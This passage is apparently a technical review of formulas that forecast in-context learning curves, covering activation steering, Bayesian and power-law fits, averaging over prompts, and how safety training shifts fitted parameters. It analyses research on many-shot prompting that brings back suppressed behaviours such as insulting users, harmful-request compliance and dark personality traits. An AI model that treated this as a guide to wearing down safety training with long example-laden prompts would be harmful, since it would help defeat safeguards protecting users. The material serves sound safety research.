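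Nguyen and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they treated a written task description as a prior and measured its value as the number of examples that would reduce error equally. In their regression setting, they compared a very precise description that had a 10% chance of being about the wrong task with a vague one that was certain to be about the right task. With no examples in the prompt, both gave the same error, and each was worth 4.7 examples. The difference between them appeared only when examples were added. After 100 examples, the precise description was worth another 83.5 examples and the vague one only 0.45.

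Seeing only the late part of a curve is less of a problem for forecasting, but it still makes the parameters hard to identify. When P₊ = 0.9, a prior of 0.2 with P₋ = 0.3 and K = 1 gives almost the same curve from four shots onwards as a prior of 0.11 with P₋ = 0.6 and K = 2.7. Either set of parameters would forecast the rest of the curve accurately, but a researcher who wanted to know the model's prior could be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

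The safest way to improve a forecast made from a few shots is to keep adding examples until the rise begins, which takes about 20 shots for model A and 50 for model B. Using K from another task would be unreliable because K varied widely in the Llama fits. Even after the rise begins, the height of the plateau remains uncertain until the curve starts to bend towards it.

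## Can a formula forecast the point at which behaviour switches?

A model's answers switch most quickly where the demonstrated behaviour and its alternative are equally likely. The belief-dynamics model of Bigelow and colleagues is designed to predict where that happens. Its formula combines the evidence from the examples with a term for activation steering:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of shots and m is the strength of the steering. The other four numbers come from fitting the formula to data. The bias b is the log-odds of the behaviour with no examples and no steering, so it is negative for behaviours the model rarely shows. The coefficient a measures how strongly the model responds to the steering vector. The last term is the evidence from the examples. Its size depends on γ. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly additional examples lose their value.

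With α = 0, every example adds the same amount to the log-odds, as in the two-task Bayesian formula. With α = 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of N, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples.

### The transition point

The demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than its alternative when the log-odds pass zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the transition point:

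N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the behaviour switches when the evidence 0.8√N reaches 4, so N* is 25 shots. Steering that adds 1.6 to the log-odds reduces the evidence needed to 2.4 and lowers N* to 9, while steering that subtracts 1.6 raises N* to 49. The table gives the probability of the behaviour in each case.

| Shots | Steering subtracts 1.6 | No steering | Steering adds 1.6 |
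|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 49 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every prompt length, but its effect on the probability depends on how likely the behaviour already is. Adding 1.6 to the log-odds raises the probability by 0.33 at nine or 25 shots, but by only about 0.01 at 100. Equal steering in opposite directions moves N* by unequal amounts, here 16 shots earlier or 24 shots later. If steering adds more than 4, the behaviour is more likely than not from the start, so there is no transition to forecast.

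Bigelow and colleagues plot behaviour against N and m and describe the result as two phases with a boundary at N*. Near the boundary, a small change in either variable can change the model's usual answer.

Small errors in the fitted numbers can cause large errors in N*. Overestimating the ratio −b/γ by 10% makes N* 21% too high when α is 0.5, and 61% too high when α is 0.8. In the unsteered example, changing α from 0.5 to 0.6 while keeping b and γ fixed moves the transition from 25 shots to 56.

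### Why evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples

Bigelow and colleagues begin with two hypotheses, that the model should express a particular personality and that it should not. They assume that each answer in the prompt that disagrees with a hypothesis lowers that hypothesis's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. Every answer in the prompt fits the personality, so each one lowers the log-likelihood of the second hypothesis by the same amount. On this assumption alone, the log-odds in favour of the personality would rise in proportion to N, the number of answers in the prompt.

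They discount this evidence to account for the power laws that others had measured. The discount comes from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), who used it in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* to describe training, not prompting. They trained small transformers on mixtures of tasks and modelled the shift from a general method of solving such tasks to memorisation of the specific tasks in the mixture. Their N counts training updates. A neural network learns less from each update than an ideal Bayesian learner would, so they replaced N with a smaller effective number. They also solved for N*, the training time at which memorisation takes over.

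Applied to examples in a prompt, the derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that the NLL of the nth example exceeds its floor by A n^(−α), where A is a constant.
2. Add up this excess over N examples. The sum is approximately A N^(1−α)/(1−α).
3. Divide by N, the corresponding total for an ideal learner if each example counts as one unit. This gives a discount of γN^(−α), where γ = A/(1−α).
4. Multiply the undiscounted evidence, N, by the discount to get γN^(1−α).

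With A = 0.4 and α = 0.5, γ is 0.8, as in the example above. The approximation in step 2 is slightly too high. It gives 4 for 25 examples, where the exact sum is 3.46, and 8 for 100 examples, where the exact sum is 7.44. The gap barely changes after the first few examples, so fitting b can correct for most of it.

A more serious problem is that the final formula contradicts the assumption in step 1. Once the behaviour is likely, the formula implies that

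NLL ≈ e^(−b − γN^(1−α))

This is a stretched exponential, an exponential in N raised to a power below 1. It eventually falls faster than any power law. The next table compares the stretched exponential with a power law for the unsteered example, taking the floor as zero.

| Shots | 1 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL assumed in step 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| NLL from the final formula | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.018 | 0.000006 |

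The two rows differ at both ends. At one shot, the demonstrated answer has a probability of 0.67 under the assumption and 0.04 under the final formula. Changing the unit chosen in step 3 would multiply every assumed NLL by the same constant, but no constant makes the rows match.

The derivation therefore supports diminishing returns better than it supports this particular curve, so the case for the formula depends on how well it fits the data. The conflict between the power law and the final formula matters more for rare failures on long prompts than for the transition point. At 400 shots, the chance that the model still gives the other answer is about 2% under the power law and about six in a million under the final formula.

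### Why steering should add a constant

The steering term is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. An activation is then a weighted sum of concept directions, which are assumed to be nearly perpendicular. If a linear readout of the activation gives the log-odds of a concept, adding m times the concept's direction raises the log-odds in proportion to m. The other concepts in the activation don't affect this increase, so it is the same for every prompt.

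*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model of a language model. In this model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor exponential in the steering strength, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The log-odds between two tokens therefore change linearly with steering strength. This supports the form of the term, but the simplified model is itself linear in the steering vector, so the result doesn't show that real models behave this way.

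Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior, because it shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. Data from a single prompt length can't separate a change in the prior from extra evidence. In the worked example, nine shots with steering of +1.6 give the same log-odds as 25 shots without steering. Varying the number of shots, N, can test the interpretation, because a change in the prior would shift the log-odds by the same amount at every N.

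### The experiments

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of statements about personality: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each set has 1,000 questions. The answer that fits the personality is "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the other half, so a model can't match the personality by always answering "Yes".

They added each steering vector at the single layer where it had the most effect (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B). They tested 25 values of N from 0 to 128 and 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10, sampling 100 random prompts for each combination. The fits used 29 of the strengths, so for each model and personality, they fitted the four numbers to 725 average probabilities.

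The main test was cross-validation. The researchers left out a group of neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and used it to predict the results for the group they had left out. They did this for each of ten groups. The table gives the correlations between predictions and measurements, as reported in the March 2026 version of the paper.

| Test | Behaviour | N* |
|---|---|---|
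| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not given |
| Traits with a high prior | 0.87 | not given |
| Permuted sentiment labels | 0.96 | not given |

Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personalities after a few examples, much sooner than the smaller models. The sentiment task is a useful check because it has nothing to do with personality. The model classified financial sentences using three labels, and the examples in the prompt systematically swapped the labels' meanings. The model needed many more examples to adopt the swapped labels than a personality, but the same formula described the change.

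The weakest result is for traits such as openness, which models already tend to express. Part of the drop to 0.87 could come from the smaller range of probabilities, since correlations tend to be lower when there is less variation. However, Bigelow and colleagues note that for these traits the curve sometimes rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than the formula allows, which suggests a real error in the formula's shape.

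### What the held-out results establish

These correlations are high, but they don't show that a model's behaviour on long prompts can be forecast from its behaviour on short ones. Cross-validation left out only steering strengths, so every fit included results from other strengths at all 25 values of N, up to 128 shots. If steering only adds a constant, predicting a missing strength means shifting a curve whose shape is already known by the right amount. This is a good test of whether the effects of steering and examples add up on the log-odds scale, but a weak test of whether γN^(1−α) holds for prompts longer than those in the data.

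A forecast from short prompts would be ambiguous, as with the Bayesian formula. With b = −4.2, γ = 1.32 and α = 0.7, the curve stays within 0.02 of the unsteered example over the first eight shots, but the transition comes at 47 shots instead of 25. The obvious test is to fit the formula to results for up to eight or 16 shots and then predict the later transitions, but Bigelow and colleagues do not report doing this.

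S-shaped curves can also correlate strongly when they switch at very different points. In the first table of this section, the unsteered curve crosses at 25 shots and the curve with 1.6 subtracted crosses at 49, but their correlation across the 25 values of N in the experiment is 0.94. Forecasts of N* that were always twice the true value would correlate perfectly with it. A developer setting a limit on prompt length would learn more from the typical error in shots.

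The choice of tasks also favoured the formula, because Bigelow and colleagues picked behaviours they expected models to adopt almost completely within 128 shots. When γ is positive and α is below 1, the formula implies that any behaviour will take over if the prompt is long enough. It can't represent a behaviour that levels off at 30%, so it needs another parameter before it can forecast whether a transition will happen. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues fitted separate levels for the start and the plateau in their version for a task about random walks on graphs (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026).

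Finally, Bigelow and colleagues say that the formula fits averages over many prompts better than it fits the raw data. An average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose half of all prompts follow the curve with a transition at nine shots and half follow the one with a transition at 49. The average probability reaches 0.5 at 25 shots, although neither kind of prompt switches there. At nine shots the average is 0.27, but half the prompts have reached a probability of 0.5. For safety, the earliest transitions may matter more than the average one.

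### Where steering stops adding

The linear steering term works only over a limited range. At large strengths, Bigelow and colleagues found that the probability of the behaviour drifted towards 0.5 whichever way they steered, even on long prompts, whereas the formula predicts that it should approach 0 or 1. The limit varied between personalities. In Llama-3.1-8B it was highest for narcissism, where weak steering also had less effect and the transition came later. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model has a weaker signal for this trait.

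Other work has found similar limits. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that stronger steering tends to bring out the target concept more, but beyond some point it noticeably harms fluency and instruction following, so overall performance peaks at moderate strength. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the decline mainly to steering pushing activations out of the region where the model produces coherent text. A linear term cannot represent such a region, so anyone using the formula has to find the region's edge by experiment.

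Steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, a small model from Microsoft. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the concept nonlinearly or not at all, or that their way of building the vector may have missed it. The formula can describe this case by setting *a* to zero, but it can't predict which models will behave this way.

An independent test shows that the effects of steering and evidence don't always add, even when steering works. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed models a record of coin tosses, steered them towards expecting heads or tails, and then added new tosses. When they kept the steering vector in place throughout, as Bigelow and colleagues had, it shifted the log-odds in Llama-3.1-8B by the same amount however many new tosses followed, which matches the formula. But in Qwen3.8-27B, the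 shift grew as new tosses were added.

Qwen3-8B departed from the formula in a different way. Steering left its prediction unchanged at first, then shifted the log-odds by 1.0 to 2.3 once there were new tosses. Steering also made the model respond much less to those tosses. Li and colleagues measured how much the predicted probability of heads changed with the share of heads in 16 new tosses, where 1 means the two changed by the same amount. Steering reduced this from 0.67 to 0.10. So steering produced a constant shift in only one of the three models where they could test it, although predicting coin tosses is a different task from matching a personality.

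The effect of steering also depends on when it is applied. When Li and colleagues applied the vector only once, at the end of the original record, 16 new tosses removed at least 88% of its effect in Llama-3.1-8B and at least 76% in Qwen3-8B. A real difference in the record lost less than 60% of its effect in both models. A neutral passage of the same length left the steering effect in place, so the new evidence removed it, not the added distance. But Qwen3.8-27B kept the effect of one-off steering at least as well as that of a real record. The term a·m in the belief-dynamics model never fades, so the formula applies only to steering that stays on while the language model reads the examples.

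## Can the data tell the rival formulas apart?

Arora and colleagues tested the rival formulas directly. They fitted the power law, the bounded power law and the Bayesian scaling law to the same curves, and added a logistic law for comparison:

NLL = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + F

This is almost the bounded power law, but the exponent applies to n/n_c instead of 1 + n/n_c. Arora and colleagues chose it because it levels off at both ends, not because any theory of in-context learning implies it. It is a useful control because, if it fits as well as the Bayesian law, the Bayesian law's good fit is weak evidence for its derivation.

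The table gives each law's NRMSE, where lower is better. The synthetic curves come from the small models trained on GINC. The real models are seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions.

| Law | Synthetic, fitted to whole curve | Synthetic, forecast from first 5% | Real models, fitted to whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
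| Bounded power | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |

### Fits to whole curves

On whole synthetic curves, the errors of the best and worst laws differ by only 0.0011, or about 4%. The logistic law's small lead over the bounded power law comes from just one of the 20 combinations of model size and example length.

The real models answered questions from six datasets: CREAK, LogiQA, three of the personality sets, and HarmBench, a collection of requests that safety-trained models should refuse. Most differences between the laws were not statistically significant, but the logistic law outperformed the Bayesian law by a small, statistically significant margin.

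HarmBench dominates the averages for real models. Its average error is between 0.62 and 0.66, depending on the law, while the average over the other five datasets is about 0.07 for all four laws. On those five, the Bayesian law does slightly worse than the rest. It comes second overall largely because of one case, Gemma 7B on HarmBench, where the error is 0.42 for the Bayesian and logistic laws, 0.58 for the bounded power law and 0.63 for the simple power law. Without that case, the Bayesian law would fall behind the bounded power law.

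The HarmBench errors are large partly because NRMSE divides by the average observed probability. A typical error of 0.05 gives an NRMSE of 0.1 if the average probability is 0.5, but 1.0 if it is 0.05. Even so, all four laws reached an NRMSE of 1.2 for Gemma 2B, so their typical error was larger than the average probability. Since the four laws usually miss by similar amounts, much of the error is probably variation that no smooth curve could capture.

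The data give some evidence against the simple power law. On the personality questions, it had the highest error for three of the four Llama models, sometimes about twice that of the best law. This is probably because it can't level off at the start of the curve, while the other three laws can.

### Forecasts from the first few shots

The Bayesian law's clearest success was in forecasting each synthetic curve from its first 5%, where it had the lowest error at all five model depths. Its error was also lowest in a second set of models that Arora and colleagues trained for equal numbers of steps, at 0.047 against 0.073 for the power law.

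The GINC models can read 1,024 tokens, enough for about 93 examples of ten tokens or 256 of three tokens, counting separators. If the prompts filled that space, 5% was between about 5 and 13 shots. Arora and colleagues also tried larger shares, and the next table averages their results across the five depths.

| Share of curve used for fitting | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
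| Bounded power | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Logistic | 0.081 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

With 10% of the curve, the simple power law is slightly ahead, and with half of it the four laws are tied. The Bayesian law's advantage is therefore limited to forecasts from very few shots. People want these forecasts most, but they also depend heavily on how many parameters a law has. For five tasks, the power law has 15 parameters and the Bayesian law has 16, while the bounded and logistic laws have 20, or four per curve, which is a lot to fit from five shots.

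Which parameters are tied also matters. Arora and colleagues tested a second version of the Bayesian law that has as many parameters as the main version but ties different ones. Its error was 0.060, close to the power law's 0.062. The untied version did far worse than either. All three versions are based on Bayes' theorem, so the theorem alone can't explain why the main version did best.

The synthetic test is also easier than the forecast a developer needs. Each GINC source had a prior of 0.2, so its curve should begin to rise within a few examples, but the curve for a suppressed behaviour with a very low prior may take longer.

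On real models, Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the first 90% of the context window and measured how well it matched the same data, so they did not test extrapolation. Yet they write in their abstract that, in all the cases they studied, Bayesian laws "accurately predict" when suppressed behaviours will return. For real models, "describe" would be more accurate than "predict", and on HarmBench the fit is often poor.

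### Why different formulas fit the same data

Formulas with three or four adjustable numbers can closely match one another over a limited range. Suppose the NLL of an answer after n shots follows a bounded power law, 1/(1 + n/10), with an exponent of 1 and no floor. The exponential 0.25 + 0.75 × 3^(−n/10) has a floor of 0.25, but it gives nearly the same values for the first 20 shots.

| Shots | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
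|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded power law | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Up to 20 shots, the curves differ by at most about 0.02, so a researcher who stopped there could reasonably choose either formula. At 200 shots, however, the power law gives the answer a probability of 0.95, while the exponential gives it 0.78.

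Exponentials and power laws differ in what psychologists call the relative learning rate, which is the share of the remaining improvement that a learner makes on each trial. As *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* explains, this rate is constant for an exponential and falls with practice for a power law. In the example, the exponential covers two-thirds of the remaining distance to its floor every ten shots. The power law covers half of its remaining distance in the first ten shots, a third in the next ten, and a tenth between 80 and 90 shots.

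To use this test, a researcher has to know the floor. If they wrongly assumed a floor of 0.25 for the power-law data, the distances to the floor at 0, 10 and 20 shots would be 0.75, 0.25 and 0.083. Each is a third of the one before, so the data would look exponential. The test is reliable only once the curve has come close to its plateau, but the differences there are small and hard to measure.

The choice of scale makes the formulas harder to tell apart. Arora and colleagues wrote all four laws as formulas for NLL but calculated NRMSE on raw probabilities. On that scale, failure rates of 2% and six in a million, as in the earlier 400-shot example, differ by only 0.02. Two laws can therefore have almost the same NRMSE but predict very different rates of rare failures on very long prompts.

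### How averaging can produce a power law

The published curves are mostly averages over many prompts or questions, and an average can have a different shape from every curve that goes into it. Suppose the error on each prompt falls exponentially, as e^(−rn), but the rate r varies between prompts. (Error here means the part of the NLL above its floor, scaled to start at 1.) Suppose also that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common distribution for positive quantities, with shape α and scale s. The probability density of a rate r is then

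r^(α−1) e^(−r/s) / (Γ(α) s^α)

where Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. To get the average error after n shots, multiply e^(−rn) by this density and integrate over all rates:

mean error = 1/(Γ(α) s^α) × ∫₀^∞ r^(α−1) e^(−r(n + 1/s)) dr

The integral equals Γ(α) (n + 1/s)^(−α). The two Γ(α) terms cancel, leaving

mean error = (1 + sn)^(−α)

This is exactly the bounded power law with no floor, an amplitude of 1 and n_c = 1/s. The average follows a power law, although no individual prompt does, because the fast prompts soon have almost no error left and the slow ones make up more and more of what remains. Novikov uses the same result to explain power laws in the training of neural networks, where different components of the error shrink at different rates.

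With α = 1 and s = 0.1, the average error is 1/(1 + n/10), the same curve as in the table above. After 100 shots it is 0.09, about 90 times the median prompt's error of 0.001, so the average does not describe a typical prompt. The slowest tenth of prompts account for about 69% of the remaining error.

Averaging over prompts weakens the apparent conflict between the power law and the Bayesian law. The Bayesian curve approaches its plateau exponentially, at a rate that depends on how informative the examples are. If that rate varies enough between prompts, every prompt could follow the Bayesian law while the average followed a power law. The power laws that Anil and colleagues measured on averaged data are therefore compatible with either law on individual prompts, since averaging identical power laws also gives a power law.

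### A measured case: repeated attempts

The averaging effect has a well-documented parallel in repeated sampling, where a model makes many independent attempts at a problem and succeeds if any attempt is correct. Earlier work found that minus the logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is puzzling, because if each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially.

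They checked this on 128 mathematics problems, using 10,000 attempts per problem from Pythia, a family of small open language models. On each problem the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula requires, while the average across problems followed a power law. The fitted exponents ranged from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest.

The spread of difficulty explains both results. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 0.09 after ten attempts. The hardest problems account for most of that average, since a problem with a success probability of 0.5 has a failure rate of only 0.001 by then.

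Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, for large k, the average follows a power law with exponent β if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(β−1), and that the converse is true under mild conditions. A power-law tail therefore requires very hard problems, but not a gamma distribution. If no problem had a success probability below 0.1, the average failure rate after 100 attempts would be less than 0.00003.

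An exception in the data supports this explanation. When researchers repeatedly tried to get harmful answers from several models, the average for Llama 3 8B Instruct changed faster than any power law. This model eventually gave harmful answers to all 159 requests, so there was no group of extremely resistant requests to produce the slow tail.

The distribution of difficulty can also improve forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated it from the success rates on individual problems and used it to calculate the average for larger k. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the averages on log-log axes. A forecaster of in-context learning could similarly fit a curve to each prompt and average the forecasts.

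The parallel is incomplete because independent attempts guarantee an exponential on each problem, but shots in a prompt are not independent. The model reads them together, and each can change how it interprets the others. Schaeffer and colleagues show that averaging can produce a power law from real model data, but whether it produced the power laws seen in in-context learning remains to be tested.

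### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. For decades they used a "power law of practice" to describe how people improve with practice. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort challenged it in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000). According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, they reanalysed 40 data sets from 24 skill-learning experiments, with 475 subjects in total. An exponential described the data better in more than 80% of individual cases, and averaging biased the results towards the power law.

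In *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of people's sense of balance, pooling the data removed the evidence that distinguished the two formulas. The power function's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's when the researchers fitted a curve to each person's data, but the difference was negligible when they fitted one curve to all 921 data points together.

But curves for individuals did not settle the dispute in favour of the exponential. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 measurements, from four cognitive tasks. A series of power laws, joined at different points in learning, fitted significantly better than a single one, even after allowing for the extra parameters. At the joins, performance usually dropped briefly and then rose above its earlier level. Averaging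 over many people would smooth out these changes, and averaging over many prompts could do the same.

Forgetting curves have been just as hard to classify. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* compares data from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who measured his own forgetting around 1880, with data from three later subjects. On average, a power function of the bounded form accounted for 98.7% of the variation, and a sum of two exponentials for 99.6%. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the power function did better for Ebbinghaus and the exponentials did better for the other three, though only narrowly for one of them.

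Even a clear power law in one individual can come from a mixture. Novikov considers a learner who masters each kind of situation the first time it occurs. If all kinds are equally common, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar one falls exponentially with experience. If the kth most common kind has probability proportional to 1/k², the chance falls roughly as one over the square root of the amount of experience. The same could happen within a single prompt if the task had many parts and some were rare in the examples.

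### Measurements that would separate the formulas

Researchers could test the averaging explanation with curves for individual prompts, but a single prompt usually gives only one noisy probability per shot, and the questions differ in difficulty. They could get a smoother curve for each series of examples by asking the same set of test questions after each example, though this takes much more compute than reading a whole curve from one pass.

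A simpler check is to compare the median error with the mean. If every prompt followed the power law in the example above, both would be 0.09 at 100 shots. If the prompts followed exponentials with gamma-distributed rates, the mean would still be 0.09 but the median would be 0.001. Agreement between the mean and median would be strong evidence against this form of averaging, but it would not rule out a mixture within each prompt.

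Forecasts for long prompts would distinguish formulas that agree on short ones. A researcher could fit every law to the first 20 shots of a real model's curve, then compare the forecasts with measurements at 100 and 200 shots. The test should include behaviours that are still rare at 20 shots as well as curves that have already flattened, and a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing changes after the last measured shot. Some curves turn downward on very long prompts, which none of these four laws can describe, so a failed forecast could count against all of them.

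Researchers should also register their predictions before measuring the long prompts, because small choices in the analysis can change which formula wins. On the synthetic data, fitting 10% of the curve instead of 5% changed the winner, and leaving out one model's results on one dataset would change the ranking on the real data. The registration should specify the formula, the number of shots used for fitting, the measurement scale and the error measure. For safety, it should also give a range for the number of shots at which the behaviour becomes likely.

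## What do the fitted parameters say about safety training?

Safety training could change an in-context learning curve in two ways. It could make the unwanted behaviour less likely at the start of the curve, in which case a longer prompt can still bring it back. Or it could stop the model from picking up the behaviour from examples, which would help at every prompt length. Researchers tell these apart by fitting the same formula before, during and after training and comparing the parameters.

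### The starting level rises but the exponent barely changes

Anil and colleagues refitted the power law at several stages of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, and of reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for responses that score well. Both used general dialogues meant to make the model helpful, harmless and honest. The unwanted behaviours included insulting a user who had asked a harmless question. Training raised the intercept, so the behaviour became less likely when the prompt contained few examples. The exponent did not fall, so each additional example still made the behaviour more likely.

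Anil and colleagues then put many-shot prompts into the training itself. The supervised version used prompts of one to ten shots, always followed by a harmless final answer, and they tested the model on up to 30 shots. After about a billion tokens, training had raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged. RL on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family gave the same result, even when such prompts made up half of the training mix. The floor F didn't change significantly either. They concluded that a lasting solution would have to lower the exponent or raise the floor.

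The measurements may not be precise enough to tell these cases apart. On the insult questions, which have long answers, the plotted NLLs lie roughly between 100 and 160. Suppose the NLL falls from 120 at two shots to 100 at 32. If training multiplied C by 4/3 and the floor were zero, the new curve would fall from 160 to 133. If training instead raised the floor by 40, it would fall from 160 to 140. The two curves differ by just 5% at 32 shots, even though the first change only delays the behaviour, while the second limits how likely the response can become, however many shots are given.

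A change in temperature could also produce a higher intercept with a similar slope. Temperature controls how sharply a model favours its preferred answers, and RL can effectively change it. When there are two possible answers, sharpening multiplies the log-odds by a constant. In the earlier belief-dynamics example, the log-odds were −4 + 0.8√N. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives −6 + 1.2√N, which raises the NLL at one shot from 3.2 to 4.8. The training would look effective on an NLL plot, even though the transition point, where the log-odds are zero, would stay at 25 shots.

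Anil and colleagues tested whether RL had raised the intercept mainly by sharpening the model's output distribution. If it had, a higher temperature should have reversed most of the rise. They measured Claude 2.0 on the insult questions at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. The intercept was lowest at 1.3, but the drop was small compared with the rise during RL. This is good evidence that sharpening was not the main cause, at least on these questions.

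The targeted training did flatten one slope. Adding more examples of harmless answers to the prompt no longer made harmless answers more likely. Anil and colleagues explain that the model had already learned what such answers look like, so it had nothing left to learn from the examples. Akata and colleagues found a milder version of this with mathematical functions. Both supervised fine-tuning and RL lowered the error at every number of examples, towards the level of their statistical benchmark.

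Training probably did not damage in-context learning in general, because the same models still learned from examples of harmful answers, which is also why the result is worrying. Fine-tuning can weaken in-context learning, however. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of simplified attention models, cites experiments in which fine-tuning improved zero-shot performance on one task but weakened learning from examples.

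### A Bayesian account of the same training

In the Bayesian scaling law, the distinction is that training could lower the prior of an unwanted task, or it could change the per-example probabilities, which reflect what the model has learned about the task. Arora and colleagues tested which happens by fine-tuning each of their small GINC models on text from only one of its five sources and then refitting the law.

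With enough supervised fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source, though larger models needed more fine-tuning. All the models used the same amount of computation in pretraining, so the difference was not simply due to small models being undertrained. The per-example probabilities of the other four sources also fell eventually, after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size. Arora and colleagues therefore claim that training changes the prior alone, but only for smaller amounts of training.

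They also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The preferred text came from the favoured source and the rejected text from one of the others. DPO lowered the per-example probabilities of every source, including the favoured one. This can happen because DPO rewards making the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text, which is possible even while both become less likely.

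All four laws fit the curves less well as DPO continued. Averaged over five model depths, the Bayesian law's NRMSE rose from 0.054 after the smallest amount of DPO in the published results to 0.119 after the largest, 100 times as much. In the models trained for equal numbers of steps, the curves after DPO were so irregular that every law's average NRMSE was above 27,000.

Supervised fine-tuning also worsened the fits, raising NRMSE from 0.034 to 0.111 over the same range. Part of both increases may be due to most sources having lower probabilities after training, which inflates NRMSE. Even so, the fitted priors are least trustworthy after heavy training, when a developer would most want to rely on them.

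### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

The evidence from real language models comes from a single pair that Arora and colleagues compared: Llama 3.1 8B Base and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Instruct had lower fitted priors on HarmBench and on the three unwanted personalities. With enough examples, however, the posterior probability of each unsafe task still levelled off near its maximum. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that instruction tuning changes the prior but not the model's knowledge of the task.

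Their other fitted parameters don't support such a clear division. The table gives the efficiency K and the probability of an answer under its own task. For the personality sets, it shows the range across the personality and its opposite.

| Dataset | K, Base | K, Instruct | Probability, Base | Probability, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
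| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

On the personality questions, K fell by more than half, while the per-example probabilities rose from around 0.6 to almost 1. The evidence from each shot is K ln(P₊/P₋), so the lower K reduces it and the higher probabilities increase it. The published parameters don't include P₋, but the questions have only two answers, so we can estimate it as 1 minus the probability of the opposite answer under the opposite personality. For psychopathy, this gives about 0.08 units of log-odds per shot in Base and 0.27 in Instruct. On this rough estimate, Instruct started with a lower prior but learned the behaviour more than three times as fast.

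HarmBench shows the reverse pattern, with a higher K and a much lower per-example probability. The lower probability could mean that Instruct never fully adopts the behaviour, or that it complies in different words, since the measurement tracks only one fixed opening phrase.

The individual fitted parameters can also be misleading. When the data cover only part of the rise, a lower prior can look like a lower K, as in the Bayesian fits discussed earlier. A more direct test would fit both models together, with the same K and per-example probabilities but separate priors, and measure how much less accurate this is than fitting them separately. A small difference would support the claim that only the prior changed.

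### How many extra shots does training buy?

Even if training changes only the starting point, the three formulas disagree about the benefit.

In the power law, the number of shots needed to reach a given NLL is proportional to C^(1/α). With α = 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of shots, for example from 10 to 40. With α = 0.25, doubling C multiplies it by 16. Anil and colleagues describe this as an exponential gain and suggest that it might be enough for models with limited context lengths.

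The Bayesian law is far less encouraging. Cutting a small prior by a factor of 100 adds about

ln(100) / (K ln(P₊/P₋))

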